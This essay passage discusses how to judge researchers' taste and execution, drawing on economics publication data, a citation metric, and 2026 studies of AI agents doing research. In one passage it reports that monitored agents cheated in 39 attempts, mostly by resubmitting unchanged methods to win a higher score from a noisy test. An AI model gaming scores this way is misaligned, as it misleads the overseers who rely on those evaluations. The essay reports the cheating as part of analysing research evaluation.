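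In *On choosing meaningful research projects in the natural sciences*, the physicists Judge, Lipartito and Casini (2018) make a simpler suggestion. They advise students to find a supervisor who doesn't insist on being an author of everything, because only a paper with a single author lets an outsider judge a young scientist who isn't already known. Van den Besselaar and Sandström think this test is out of date, since hardly anyone can do research alone. That is true of biology, which needs laboratories and animals, and of work on the largest AI models, but less true of theory or of experiments on small models that fit on one graphics card. Alignment researchers also post proposals and early results under a single name far more often than biologists do. A conversation with a mentor may still have prompted the question in such a post, but the post has a date and one author, which makes it easier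 to ask where the question came from.

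## Economics papers scored separately for idea and execution

Van den Besselaar and Sandström could estimate whether a scientist's topics were their own, but not whether the work was good. In *Merit or networks?* (2026), Ning Li of Tsinghua University scored thousands of economics papers separately for idea and execution, then checked how well each score predicted which journal would publish the paper.

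Economics suits this kind of study. Economists circulate working papers before journals judge them, so anyone can read the text as it stood before an editor's decision. They also largely agree that five general journals, known as the Top-5, rank highest, followed by the leading "top-field" journals of each speciality.

### How Li measured ideas and execution

Li used papers issued between 2010 and 2015 by the National Bureau of Economic Research, which runs a leading series of working papers. Of these, 6,208 received an idea score.

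To score the idea, Li reduced each paper to a short summary of its question and contribution, without the names of authors, institutions or journals. Two language models used the summary to estimate how likely the paper was to reach each of four journal tiers, from 1 ("limited") to 4 ("exceptional"). The idea score is their average expected tier, so a paper with an even chance of the top two tiers scores 3.5. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained each model on summaries of several thousand published papers, labelled with the tier of the journal. On 200 economics summaries held back from training, the best single model predicted the right tier 69.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

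The execution score came from applying a six-item rubric to the full text. The items were writing, identification (how convincingly the paper separates cause and effect from coincidence), statistical methods, robustness checks, explanation of why the effect occurs and where else it would hold, and contribution.

Li measured three other things that might affect placement. An index of connections covered factors such as links to journal editors and the prestige of the authors' institutions. An index of author ability covered earlier publications. Both indexes used only information from before the working paper came out. The third measure was a rating of the same short summary by a general-purpose language model with no training on journal outcomes.

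The main outcome was whether a paper reached a top-field journal or better. Of the 5,848 papers with all five measures, 2,325 did. Li modelled this as

Y = α + β₁(idea) + β₂(execution) + β₃(connections) + β₄(ability) + β₅(general-purpose score) + controls + error

where Y is 1 for a paper that reached that level and 0 for any other, and the controls are field, year and number of authors. With everything else held constant, an execution score one standard deviation higher went with a 15-point higher chance of reaching a top-field journal or better. For the idea score the figure was 7 points.

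Li also worked out how much of the variation in placement each measure explains. When measures overlap, whichever enters the model first is credited with the variation they share, so Li averaged over every possible order. Suppose, with invented numbers, that idea scores alone explain 6% of the variation, execution scores alone explain 10%, and the two together explain 13%. Idea scores add 6 points if they enter first and 3 if they enter second, for an average of 4.5. Execution scores add 10 or 7, for an average of 8.5. The table shows each measure's share of the explained variation for four outcomes.

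| | Published in any ranked journal | Top-field or better | Top-5 | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | 61.5% | 37.3% | 15.6% | 61.1% |
| Connections | 15.3% | 24.2% | 38.8% | 18.7% |
| Idea | 9.5% | 16.4% | 13.1% | 10.1% |
| Author ability | 11.5% | 13.9% | 18.7% | 8.7% |
| General-purpose model's score | 2.2% | 8.2% | 13.9% | 1.4% |
| Variation explained by all five | 5.6% | 19.6% | 17.3% | 9.4% |

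In the last row, the five measures together explain only about a fifth of the variation between papers for the main outcome. Execution's 37.3% share of that fifth is therefore about 7% of all the variation, and the idea's 16.4% share is about 3%. The unexplained variation could come from referees, revisions, luck or anything else that Li did not measure.

The idea also gets slightly less credit than it should, because the general-purpose model rated the same summary. Adding that model's share raises the idea to 24.6% for the main outcome, still well below execution, and to 27.0% for the Top-5, well above execution's 15.6%.

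### What a good placement tells a reader

Papers with better ideas also tended to have better execution (correlation 0.36). There were 291 papers in the bottom third for ideas and the top third for execution, compared with about 625 expected if the two scores were unrelated. The next table compares the four extreme groups. "Unmatched" means that Li could not match the paper to any of the ranked journals.

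| Idea score | Execution score | Papers | Top-field or better | Top-5 | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 1,062 | 11.8% | 3.2% | 46.9% |
| Low | High | 291 | 48.1% | 8.2% | 20.6% |
| High | Low | 394 | 32.0% | 9.6% | 40.1% |
| High | High | 927 | 67.1% | 35.7% | 21.0% |

Among papers with weak ideas, those with strong execution had a much lower unmatched rate than those with weak execution (20.6% versus 46.9%) and were about four times as likely to reach a top-field journal or better (48.1% versus 11.8%). Papers with weak ideas and strong execution also did better on both measures than papers with strong ideas and weak execution. Among well-executed papers, a strong idea made no difference to the unmatched rate. Only publication in a Top-5 journal seemed to require both, since papers with just one had less than a 10% chance of it.

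Where this holds, a good placement is stronger evidence of good execution than of a good idea, but the difference is smaller than the shares suggest. A hiring committee infers skills from placements, and Li's counts allow the same calculation. About a third of all papers were in the top group for ideas, and about a third were in the top group for execution. Among papers that reached a top-field journal or better, 49% were in the top group for execution and 46% for ideas. For the Top-5, both figures were 61%. The gap is small because good ideas and good execution usually occurred in the same papers, so evidence of one is indirect evidence of the other.

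A missing journal placement distinguishes idea from execution a little better. Of the unmatched papers, 23% were in the top group for execution and 29% were in the top group for ideas. Even among the 63 papers in the top 1% for ideas, 17.5% were unmatched. So a committee shouldn't assume that a candidate's working paper had a bad question just because no journal took it.

A reader also has to allow for the authors' connections. Among papers whose ideas the models rated "fair", 1.9% of those by unconnected authors reached the Top-5, compared with 14.1% of those by highly connected authors. Li calls this favouritism, but also thinks editors may know something about these authors that the text doesn't show, such as how well they are likely to revise a paper. Either way, a junior economist with a well-connected co-author may have a better placement than their own work would have earned.

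### Problems with the two scores

The idea score is partly circular, because Gong and colleagues trained the models to predict journal tiers and Li used the score to explain them. Li found that only 42 of the 6,208 papers had been in the training data, and removing them barely changed the result. Circularity should also favour the idea score, but execution still came out ahead.

Other weaknesses could make the idea look less important than it is. A short summary leaves out much of what makes an idea good, and noise in a measure usually has this effect. The models also learned from recent papers, while Li's sample is from 2010 to 2015. When Gong and colleagues tested a similar gap in management research, a model trained on older papers got 46.7% of recent ones right, compared with 58.3% for a model trained on recent papers.

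A more serious problem is that the execution score includes part of the idea. "Contribution" is one of its six items, and how much a paper contributes depends heavily on its question. Identification is also hard to classify. An economist who wants to know what minimum wages do to employment might compare towns on either side of a state border, and noticing that comparison could count as part of the idea or part of the execution. Li (2026), in *The Ideation Bottleneck*, a companion paper, calls the choice of identification strategy "a fundamentally idea-level choice" and includes it in the summary from which the models judge ideas. Yet it is also the most heavily weighted item in that paper's execution rubric, so Li counts what the first section calls a choice of approach toward both idea and execution.

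The companion paper gives some reason to suspect that this overlap matters. Li describes the rubric as the same in both studies, but the companion paper lists data quality where *Merit or networks?* lists contribution. In the companion paper, the correlation between idea and execution across 953 papers was only 0.10. It might be lower because the rubric leaves out contribution, but AI systems wrote 912 of those papers, so the two correlations are hard to compare.

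Scores on the six items were also correlated, with a single overall factor accounting for 68.6% of their variation, much like the mentors' ratings of MATS fellows. The scores may partly reflect a general impression that a paper is good, in which case some of the 37.3% attributed to execution is due to the idea.

A cleaner test would assign ideas to researchers at random, so that good ideas would not go disproportionately to people who execute well. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* did this in another setting, where 43 expert researchers each worked for more than 100 hours on an idea written by either an expert or a language model.

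Gong and colleagues warn that journal tiers are a proxy for a field's judgement and don't measure merit, and that models trained on them may inherit editors' preference for incremental work. If economics journals undervalue unusual questions, Li's idea score undervalues them too, and the regression could not detect it. Nielsen's problem-creators, whose questions may take years to prove valuable, would probably do badly on both journal placement and Li's idea score.

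Finally, Li's scores rate papers rather than individual researchers. The average paper had two and a half authors, who all get the same two scores. Li comes closest to studying individuals in a check on 1,174 authors with at least two papers each. When Li compared an author's papers only with each other, the link between idea score and placement was about two-thirds as strong as in the whole sample. So the score reflects more than the author's reputation, but it doesn't show whether that author or a co-author came up with a paper's idea.

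Li also cautions that the estimates apply to an elite, well-connected group of economists. Alignment research has no agreed ranking of journals, so the exact shares don't apply to it.

### What earns citations

Citations, another common measure of success, depend even more on execution in Li's data. A one-standard-deviation rise in the execution score went with a rise of 0.602 in the logarithm of citations, compared with 0.123 for the idea score. If these are natural logarithms, that is about 83% more citations for execution and 13% more for the idea. Among papers in the same tier of journal, the 0.123 for the idea score fell to 0.054.

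Li concludes that the idea score is a better guide to what the top journals accept than to what other economists later cite. That is plausible, since Gong and colleagues trained it on the journals' choices. Economists may also cite a paper for its useful data or methods, which would reward execution whatever the question. The execution score also includes "contribution", so some of its lead here may again come from the idea.

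### A citation measure that its designers call taste

The citation result casts doubt on using citations to judge how well a researcher chooses problems. *A Measure of Research Taste* (Koltun and Hafner, 2021) proposes roughly that, defining taste as a researcher's consistency in producing high-impact work, as measured by citations. This differs from every meaning in the first section because it describes how the papers turned out and leaves open who chose their problems.

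They were reacting to the h-index, the largest number h such that a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. Publishing another paper can never lower someone's h-index, so it gives researchers a reason to publish as much as possible. Koltun and Hafner wanted every paper to have a cost. Their measure, CAP, is

CAP = Σᵢ [Cᵢ − Aᵢ − P ≥ 0]

where Cᵢ is the number of citations to paper i, Aᵢ is its number of authors, and P is the number of papers the researcher published in a five-year period. The bracket is 1 when the condition inside it is true and 0 when it is false. In other words, CAP counts the papers that have at least as many citations as their number of authors plus the researcher's total number of papers. The period ends two years before the year of the score, to give papers time to collect citations. For example, CAP for 2020 uses papers from 2014 to 2018 and citations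 up to the end of 2020.

Each new paper therefore raises the number of citations that all the others need to count. Ignoring the adjustment for authors, someone with 10 papers needs 10 citations on a paper for it to count, and someone with 100 papers needs 100. Among the 100 researchers with the highest CAP in each of four fields, CAP's correlation with the number of papers published was only 0.24, compared with 0.87 for the h-index.

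This captures one choice, whether a finished piece of work is worth publishing. It also penalises some failures, since a published paper that nobody cites raises P. But it does not penalise projects the researcher abandoned before publication.

CAP also doesn't distinguish an agenda-setter from an engineer. Over five years, two hypothetical researchers, Mara and Tom, publish six five-author papers together and nothing else. Mara proposes every project, and Tom builds the software and runs the experiments. A paper counts if it has at least 11 citations (five authors plus six papers).

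| Paper | Citations | Counts for Mara | Counts for Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 90 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 30 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 12 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 8 | No | No |
| 6 | 3 | No | No |
| CAP | | 4 | 4 |

Both get a CAP of 4, although Mara chose all the projects. The formula uses the number of authors but not their order or roles, so it cannot distinguish between the two.

Suppose that Tom also helps other teams with 20 more papers, again with five authors each. His P rises to 26, and a paper now needs 31 citations to count. If the other teams chose well and their papers have 60 citations each, all 20 count, along with two of the papers with Mara, and his CAP is 22. If the other teams' papers have 15 citations each, none of them count and his CAP is 2. Tom did the same work in both cases and chose none of the questions, but his measured "taste" is more than five times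 Mara's in the first case and half of hers in the second.

Koltun and Hafner acknowledge that citations follow fashion. Their ten highest-scoring computer scientists all worked in one area of AI, computer vision, which they attribute partly to uneven coverage in their database. They suggest that a new doctoral student might use such a measure to pick an adviser, but they don't discuss how to divide credit for a choice of problem among co-authors. A student who wants to learn how to choose problems would do better to ask the adviser's former students whose idea their projects were.

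## AI agents that carry out research questions set by people

An outsider reading any of the papers by Mara and Tom has to ask who had the idea. When AI agents do the research, the experimenter can decide before the work starts which choices people will make and which the agent will make. An agent here is a language model connected to software that lets it search the web, write code and run experiments for hours or days on its own. Several groups ran studies like this in 2026, mainly to find out how much of AI research could be handed over to agents, and they divided the choices differently.

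### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other asked for a way to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike the examples it was given. The researchers who wrote the two papers also wrote the questions for the agents, and gave no hints about promising approaches. People therefore chose the agenda and the project, and the agents made every choice below that level.

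An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with full web access, time on rented processors and $3,000 for model use. People stepped in three times, to fix a software fault, to extend the deadline by a day and to ask for a more readable draft. The human authors then graded the results as conference reviewers. They gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the tables paper 1, both clear rejections.

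The agents handled the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the study, nine of eleven collaborators had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The reviews and the agents' logs show reasons for rejection in both the choice of problems and the execution.

| Reason | Persona paper | Tables paper | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
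| Poor data and tests | Hand-picked traits, little training data, a possibly circular measure | Artificial changes to the data until the last experiments | Choice of experiment |
| Settling too early | Settled on a method 5 hours into a planned 42 of exploration | Ruled out six approaches in 14 hours and tried no others | Choice of approach |
| Weak analysis | Results that seemed to follow from after-the-fact decisions | Concluded from a few failures that no method could work | Execution |
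| Poor writing | Dense, hedged text with no figures in the main part | Important findings buried in engineering detail | Execution |
| Poor use of resources | About a third of the model budget spent | About 40% spent | Execution |

The agents' choices during the research hurt their papers more than the other flaws did. One reviewer found a paper's data arbitrary, a problem that better prose would not have fixed. Both reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas, but the agents rejected those hypotheses after small, weak tests and turned to less interesting ones. A poor choice of question can't explain the result, because people had set the question.

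The agents' response to criticism is harder to classify. Each agent could send its draft to a second copy of the model acting as referee. Over many rounds the referee never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections human reviewers later made, including one about the hand-picked traits. Both agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but neither started again. Knowing when to give up on an approach is part of research taste in the wide sense, so this looks like a failure of choice. Kirgis and colleagues call it a lack of creative problem-solving, but some of their co-authors blame faulty reasoning or an inability to let go of an early conclusion. They also caution that a referee that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate, since both papers were bad.

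Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own answers to the same questions. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. To check whether the agent software had caused the failures, the team repeated the tables question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, and saw most of the same failures. A bigger limitation is that nobody gave a human researcher the same six days. The human authors had spent months on their papers and used far more computing time, so the study shows that the agents fell short of a good conference paper, but not that a person would have done better in a week.

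### Ten failures that come with a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents had much less to decide. People picked ten known ways in which language models misbehave, such as lying under pressure or agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, and chose the benchmarks that measure each one. The agents, which also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had to invent training methods that reduced the misbehaviour. Anthropic's blog had earlier published the study under a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

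For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

If the untrained model scores 0.4, the trained one 0.7 and a perfect model 1, the method has closed half the gap (0.3/0.6). The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of this fraction across three to five benchmarks. With two benchmarks, closing half of each gap scores 0.5, while closing 90% of one and 10% of the other scores √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, so an agent couldn't do well by fixing only one symptom. A method also failed if the model got clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

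Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours and could see one another's results. The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

For a human comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers who had worked on technical AI safety for two and a half years on average and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours to devise a method, and the team faithfully implemented the 30 resulting ideas. The best agent method beat the best human method on all seven failures that the researchers tackled, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

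Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers submitted one design and never saw its score, whereas the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts and so partly reflects luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the score and passed the check on general abilities, which made the human result easy to beat. Stronger researchers may also have been available. The result is good evidence that agents can search through many methods cheaply, at about $4 an hour in model costs compared with the $150 that the researchers received, but weak evidence that an agent would have a better idea than a researcher if each had one attempt.

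The team also tested whether it helps to have people choose the approach. It started 30 groups of agents from a human idea and let 30 others pick their own direction, and the two sets did about equally well. But every run began with a survey of published work, so none was free of human ideas. The agents relied heavily on that literature. On the problem of models habitually agreeing with users, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own better answers, following an approach that people had published in 2023.

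In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier Anthropic study, Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that direction did help. Their nine agents, running on Claude Opus 4.6, had to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. When each agent started from a different direction, the group improved faster and ended with better results than a group without directions, which soon crowded into a few approaches. The two studies used different problems and models, and the later agents had read a survey first, so the results don't settle how much a person's choice of approach adds.

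Since Kirgis's agents and Chen's ran on the same model, the task probably explains most of the difference in their success. In Chen's study, people had already decided what would count as an answer, which is a large part of choosing a project. Kirgis's agents had to decide that for themselves, and did so badly. Wen and colleagues similarly conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations.

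Much of alignment research, however, has no agreed way to score results. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that agents doing this research might produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, leaving everyone wrongly confident that a system is safe. The rejected NeurIPS papers were a mild case, because experts who had spent months on the same question could see what was wrong.

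### The research intern at OpenAI

Both groups of agents worked inside an experiment, whereas OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's own researchers use agents. By its own measurements, OpenAI has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

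By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this measures how much work OpenAI hands over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI doesn't say whether those interventions corrected mistakes or changed the direction of the work.

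OpenAI also sorted what its agents wrote by phase of research. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction, which fits the claim that people set the priorities. But that fraction would probably be small in any case, because a decision about what to study may take one paragraph and the code that follows may run to thousands of lines. A one-paragraph suggestion from an agent barely registers in this measure, even if a researcher adopts it.

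### Agreement with other researchers as a test of taste

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, tested whether agents choose research problems well by comparing their choices with those of human researchers. They had agents using six language models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature of four areas of AI up to the end of 2025, then compared the proposals with the papers that people published in those areas in 2026.

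A language model reduced each paper and proposal to five elements: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. A second model then judged whether two documents agreed on each element. Agreement on a rare element counts for more, with a weight of

w = −log₂ p

where p is the share of human papers that agree with some other human paper on that element. In machine-learning systems, one of the four areas, 28% of papers share their problem with another paper and 4% share their approach. The weights are therefore about 1.8 and 4.6, and a shared approach counts two and a half times as much as a shared problem.

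On average, the proposals matched the ideas in the 2026 papers at only 18% of the level at which those papers matched one another, and the literature they cited at 26%. Agents matched people on problems and motivations far more often than on approaches or research plans. Writing up to 17 times as many proposals didn't close the gap. Similarly, the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues started from sensible hypotheses but couldn't turn them into good tests.

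Zhong and colleagues describe matching few human ideas as a lack of research taste, but their own blind review gives reasons to doubt this. Eleven reviewers scored 192 documents, half of them human papers, without being told which were which. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of the six models and got the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few and got the highest rating of any model, 46.9, close to the human papers' 49.5. Proposals with a human counterpart got almost the same overall rating as those without one (39 against 38), though reviewers gave those with a counterpart a better chance of success (54 against 47).

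Matching a community's choices also differs in principle from choosing well. The papers of 2026 show which projects people had the money, equipment and supervisors to finish. A whole community can also be wrong, and the researcher who spent years on Bayesian machine learning would have matched his colleagues very well. One of Nielsen's problem-creators would also score lower on such a test, at least until other people took up the question. The same limit applies to *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026), which turns a human paper's writing choices into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a result is a headline finding, and counts a "yes" when another paper makes the same choice.

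*Can Frontier Models Autocomplete Safety Research?*, a LessWrong post, reports a smaller test at the level of individual experiments. It gave seven models only the main finding of each of four alignment papers and asked them to guess the hidden experiments. With up to 64 guesses each, the models together recovered all 8 hidden results of one paper but only 2 of 7 for another. The five they missed involved inoculation prompting, a technique in which the training prompt openly asks for bad behaviour so that the model is less likely to show it elsewhere. Linking the main finding to that technique required knowledge of a different line of work.

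The writer accepts that a paper follows one good path among many, and thinks several of the guesses that didn't match the papers were sound experiments. A commenter pointed out errors in how the post checked whether the models had already seen the papers. The writer ran another check, and the writer and commenter agreed that the models' memory of the papers probably didn't explain the results. Because the test used four papers and a language model as judge, I would trust the contrast between the easiest and hardest papers more than any ranking of the models.

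A third approach tests whether models can pick the research proposals that experts prefer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) is the benchmark, described in the first section, that Anthropic built from safety researchers' ratings. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the researchers' preferred proposal in 60% of 92 pairs, narrowly better than chance. The estimate for human experts is 77%, but it applies only to pairs left after heavy filtering. Before discussing their ratings, researchers agreed with one another on 53% of comparisons, about the rate expected by chance. Part of what the models fail to predict may therefore be preferences particular to this group.

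### Reading a person's papers when agents did some of the work

Suppose, with invented numbers, that strong executors used to finish a polished empirical paper within a year 60% of the time, and weak ones 20% of the time. A committee that thought a candidate had a 50% chance of being a strong executor would have raised its estimate to 75% after seeing such a paper. If agents do most of the engineering and the rates rise to 80% and 60%, the same paper raises the estimate only to 57%.

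AI agents should most weaken a research record as evidence of the skills they supply most easily, such as writing code and running many experiments. *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, by a researcher whose team tries to break neural networks into understandable parts, estimates that AI tools had recently made the team one and a half to two times as fast. The team had spent much of its time testing many settings on small models. The estimate is one person's impression of one project, but this kind of work used to distinguish fast researchers from slow ones. In 2024, yams and colleagues advised preferring the postdoc with more papers when quality is equal, but that advice is less useful if the extra papers come from better tools.

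Some of the difference in output between researchers may come from their employers' budgets. At OpenAI, the median researcher by agent use now uses more than $600 of model time a day at public prices, and the top tenth use more than $7,000. An independent researcher on a small grant can't match that, so a researcher's output depends on the employer even more than it used to.

Human execution still matters. Kirgis's agents analysed and wrote badly, and OpenAI's agents needed frequent steering on longer tasks. A careful analysis that doesn't claim too much is now better evidence of the candidate's own skill than a large body of code, and knowing when to interrupt an agent is now an execution skill too.

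Agents also weaken the evidence about choosing problems, because they make it easy to try many questions and leave out the failures. In the first section's invented example, good choosers succeeded 30% of the time and others 10%, so one success raised the estimate that a candidate was a good chooser from 50% to 75%. Now suppose the candidate had agents try ten questions and shows only the best result. A good chooser gets at least one success 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰) and anyone else 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), so the estimate rises only to 60%. Some agents did something similar in Chen's study, where monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score from a noisy test.

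The agent may also have suggested the question. By Schulman's standard, a person who picks the best of twenty suggestions is still choosing. But models' first ideas often resemble those of experts, so a sensible hypothesis or an expected control experiment is now weak evidence of the judgement of whoever put it in the paper. This problem seems worst for short written proposals, given the cheating on MATS's taste test. A link like the one to inoculation prompting, which no model proposed, is better evidence of judgement, but only while models fail to propose such links.

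Agents could make some failures in a research record easier to interpret. A failure like Redwood's injury classifier is usually hard to learn from because poor execution may have caused it. If agents can do competent engineering for almost anyone, a failure is better evidence about the question and the approach. This holds only if the person chose both, and only in fields where the agents' weakness in designing experiments doesn't cause the failure.

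Laboratories say that human judgement is becoming the scarce part of research. Wen and colleagues wrote that each hour spent on a well-specified problem is an hour not spent on "the vaguer, riskier bets ...". OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. The employers whom MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected to want more Connectors within two years. These are forecasts about the work, and two of the three come from companies that sell the agents. Shah's team, however, was short of implementers that same winter. None of these accounts describes employers changing how they read a candidate's papers.

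### Saying what the agent did

Contribution statements could help show who chose a question, but a standard list of roles credits people, so an author still gets the "conceptualization" credit if an agent proposed the question. Companies don't always report the help either. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks, yet the 81-page document OpenAI published about the model doesn't mention this. OpenAI has since argued that the law should require AI companies to track publicly how far their research is automated. Under such a rule, readers would see totals for each company, but not who chose the question in a given paper.

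Chen and colleagues used a more precise rule for their 28 human researchers, who could use AI assistants to find papers and write up an idea as long as the concept was their own. The rule separates choice from execution, and a journal or fellowship could adopt it. But it would be hard to enforce, because nobody can tell from a finished proposal where the concept came from.

Their rules for the agents were stricter and easier to check. Before each training run, the agent had to write a short paper describing the method and the reasons for it, and the system locked the text before any result came in. A second model compared the paper with the code. Few human projects leave such a good record of what someone intended before they knew the outcome. A researcher who works with agents produces a similar record anyway, because the saved logs show what the person asked for, what the agent suggested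 and when the direction changed. A candidate who kept those logs could show an employer which choices were theirs.
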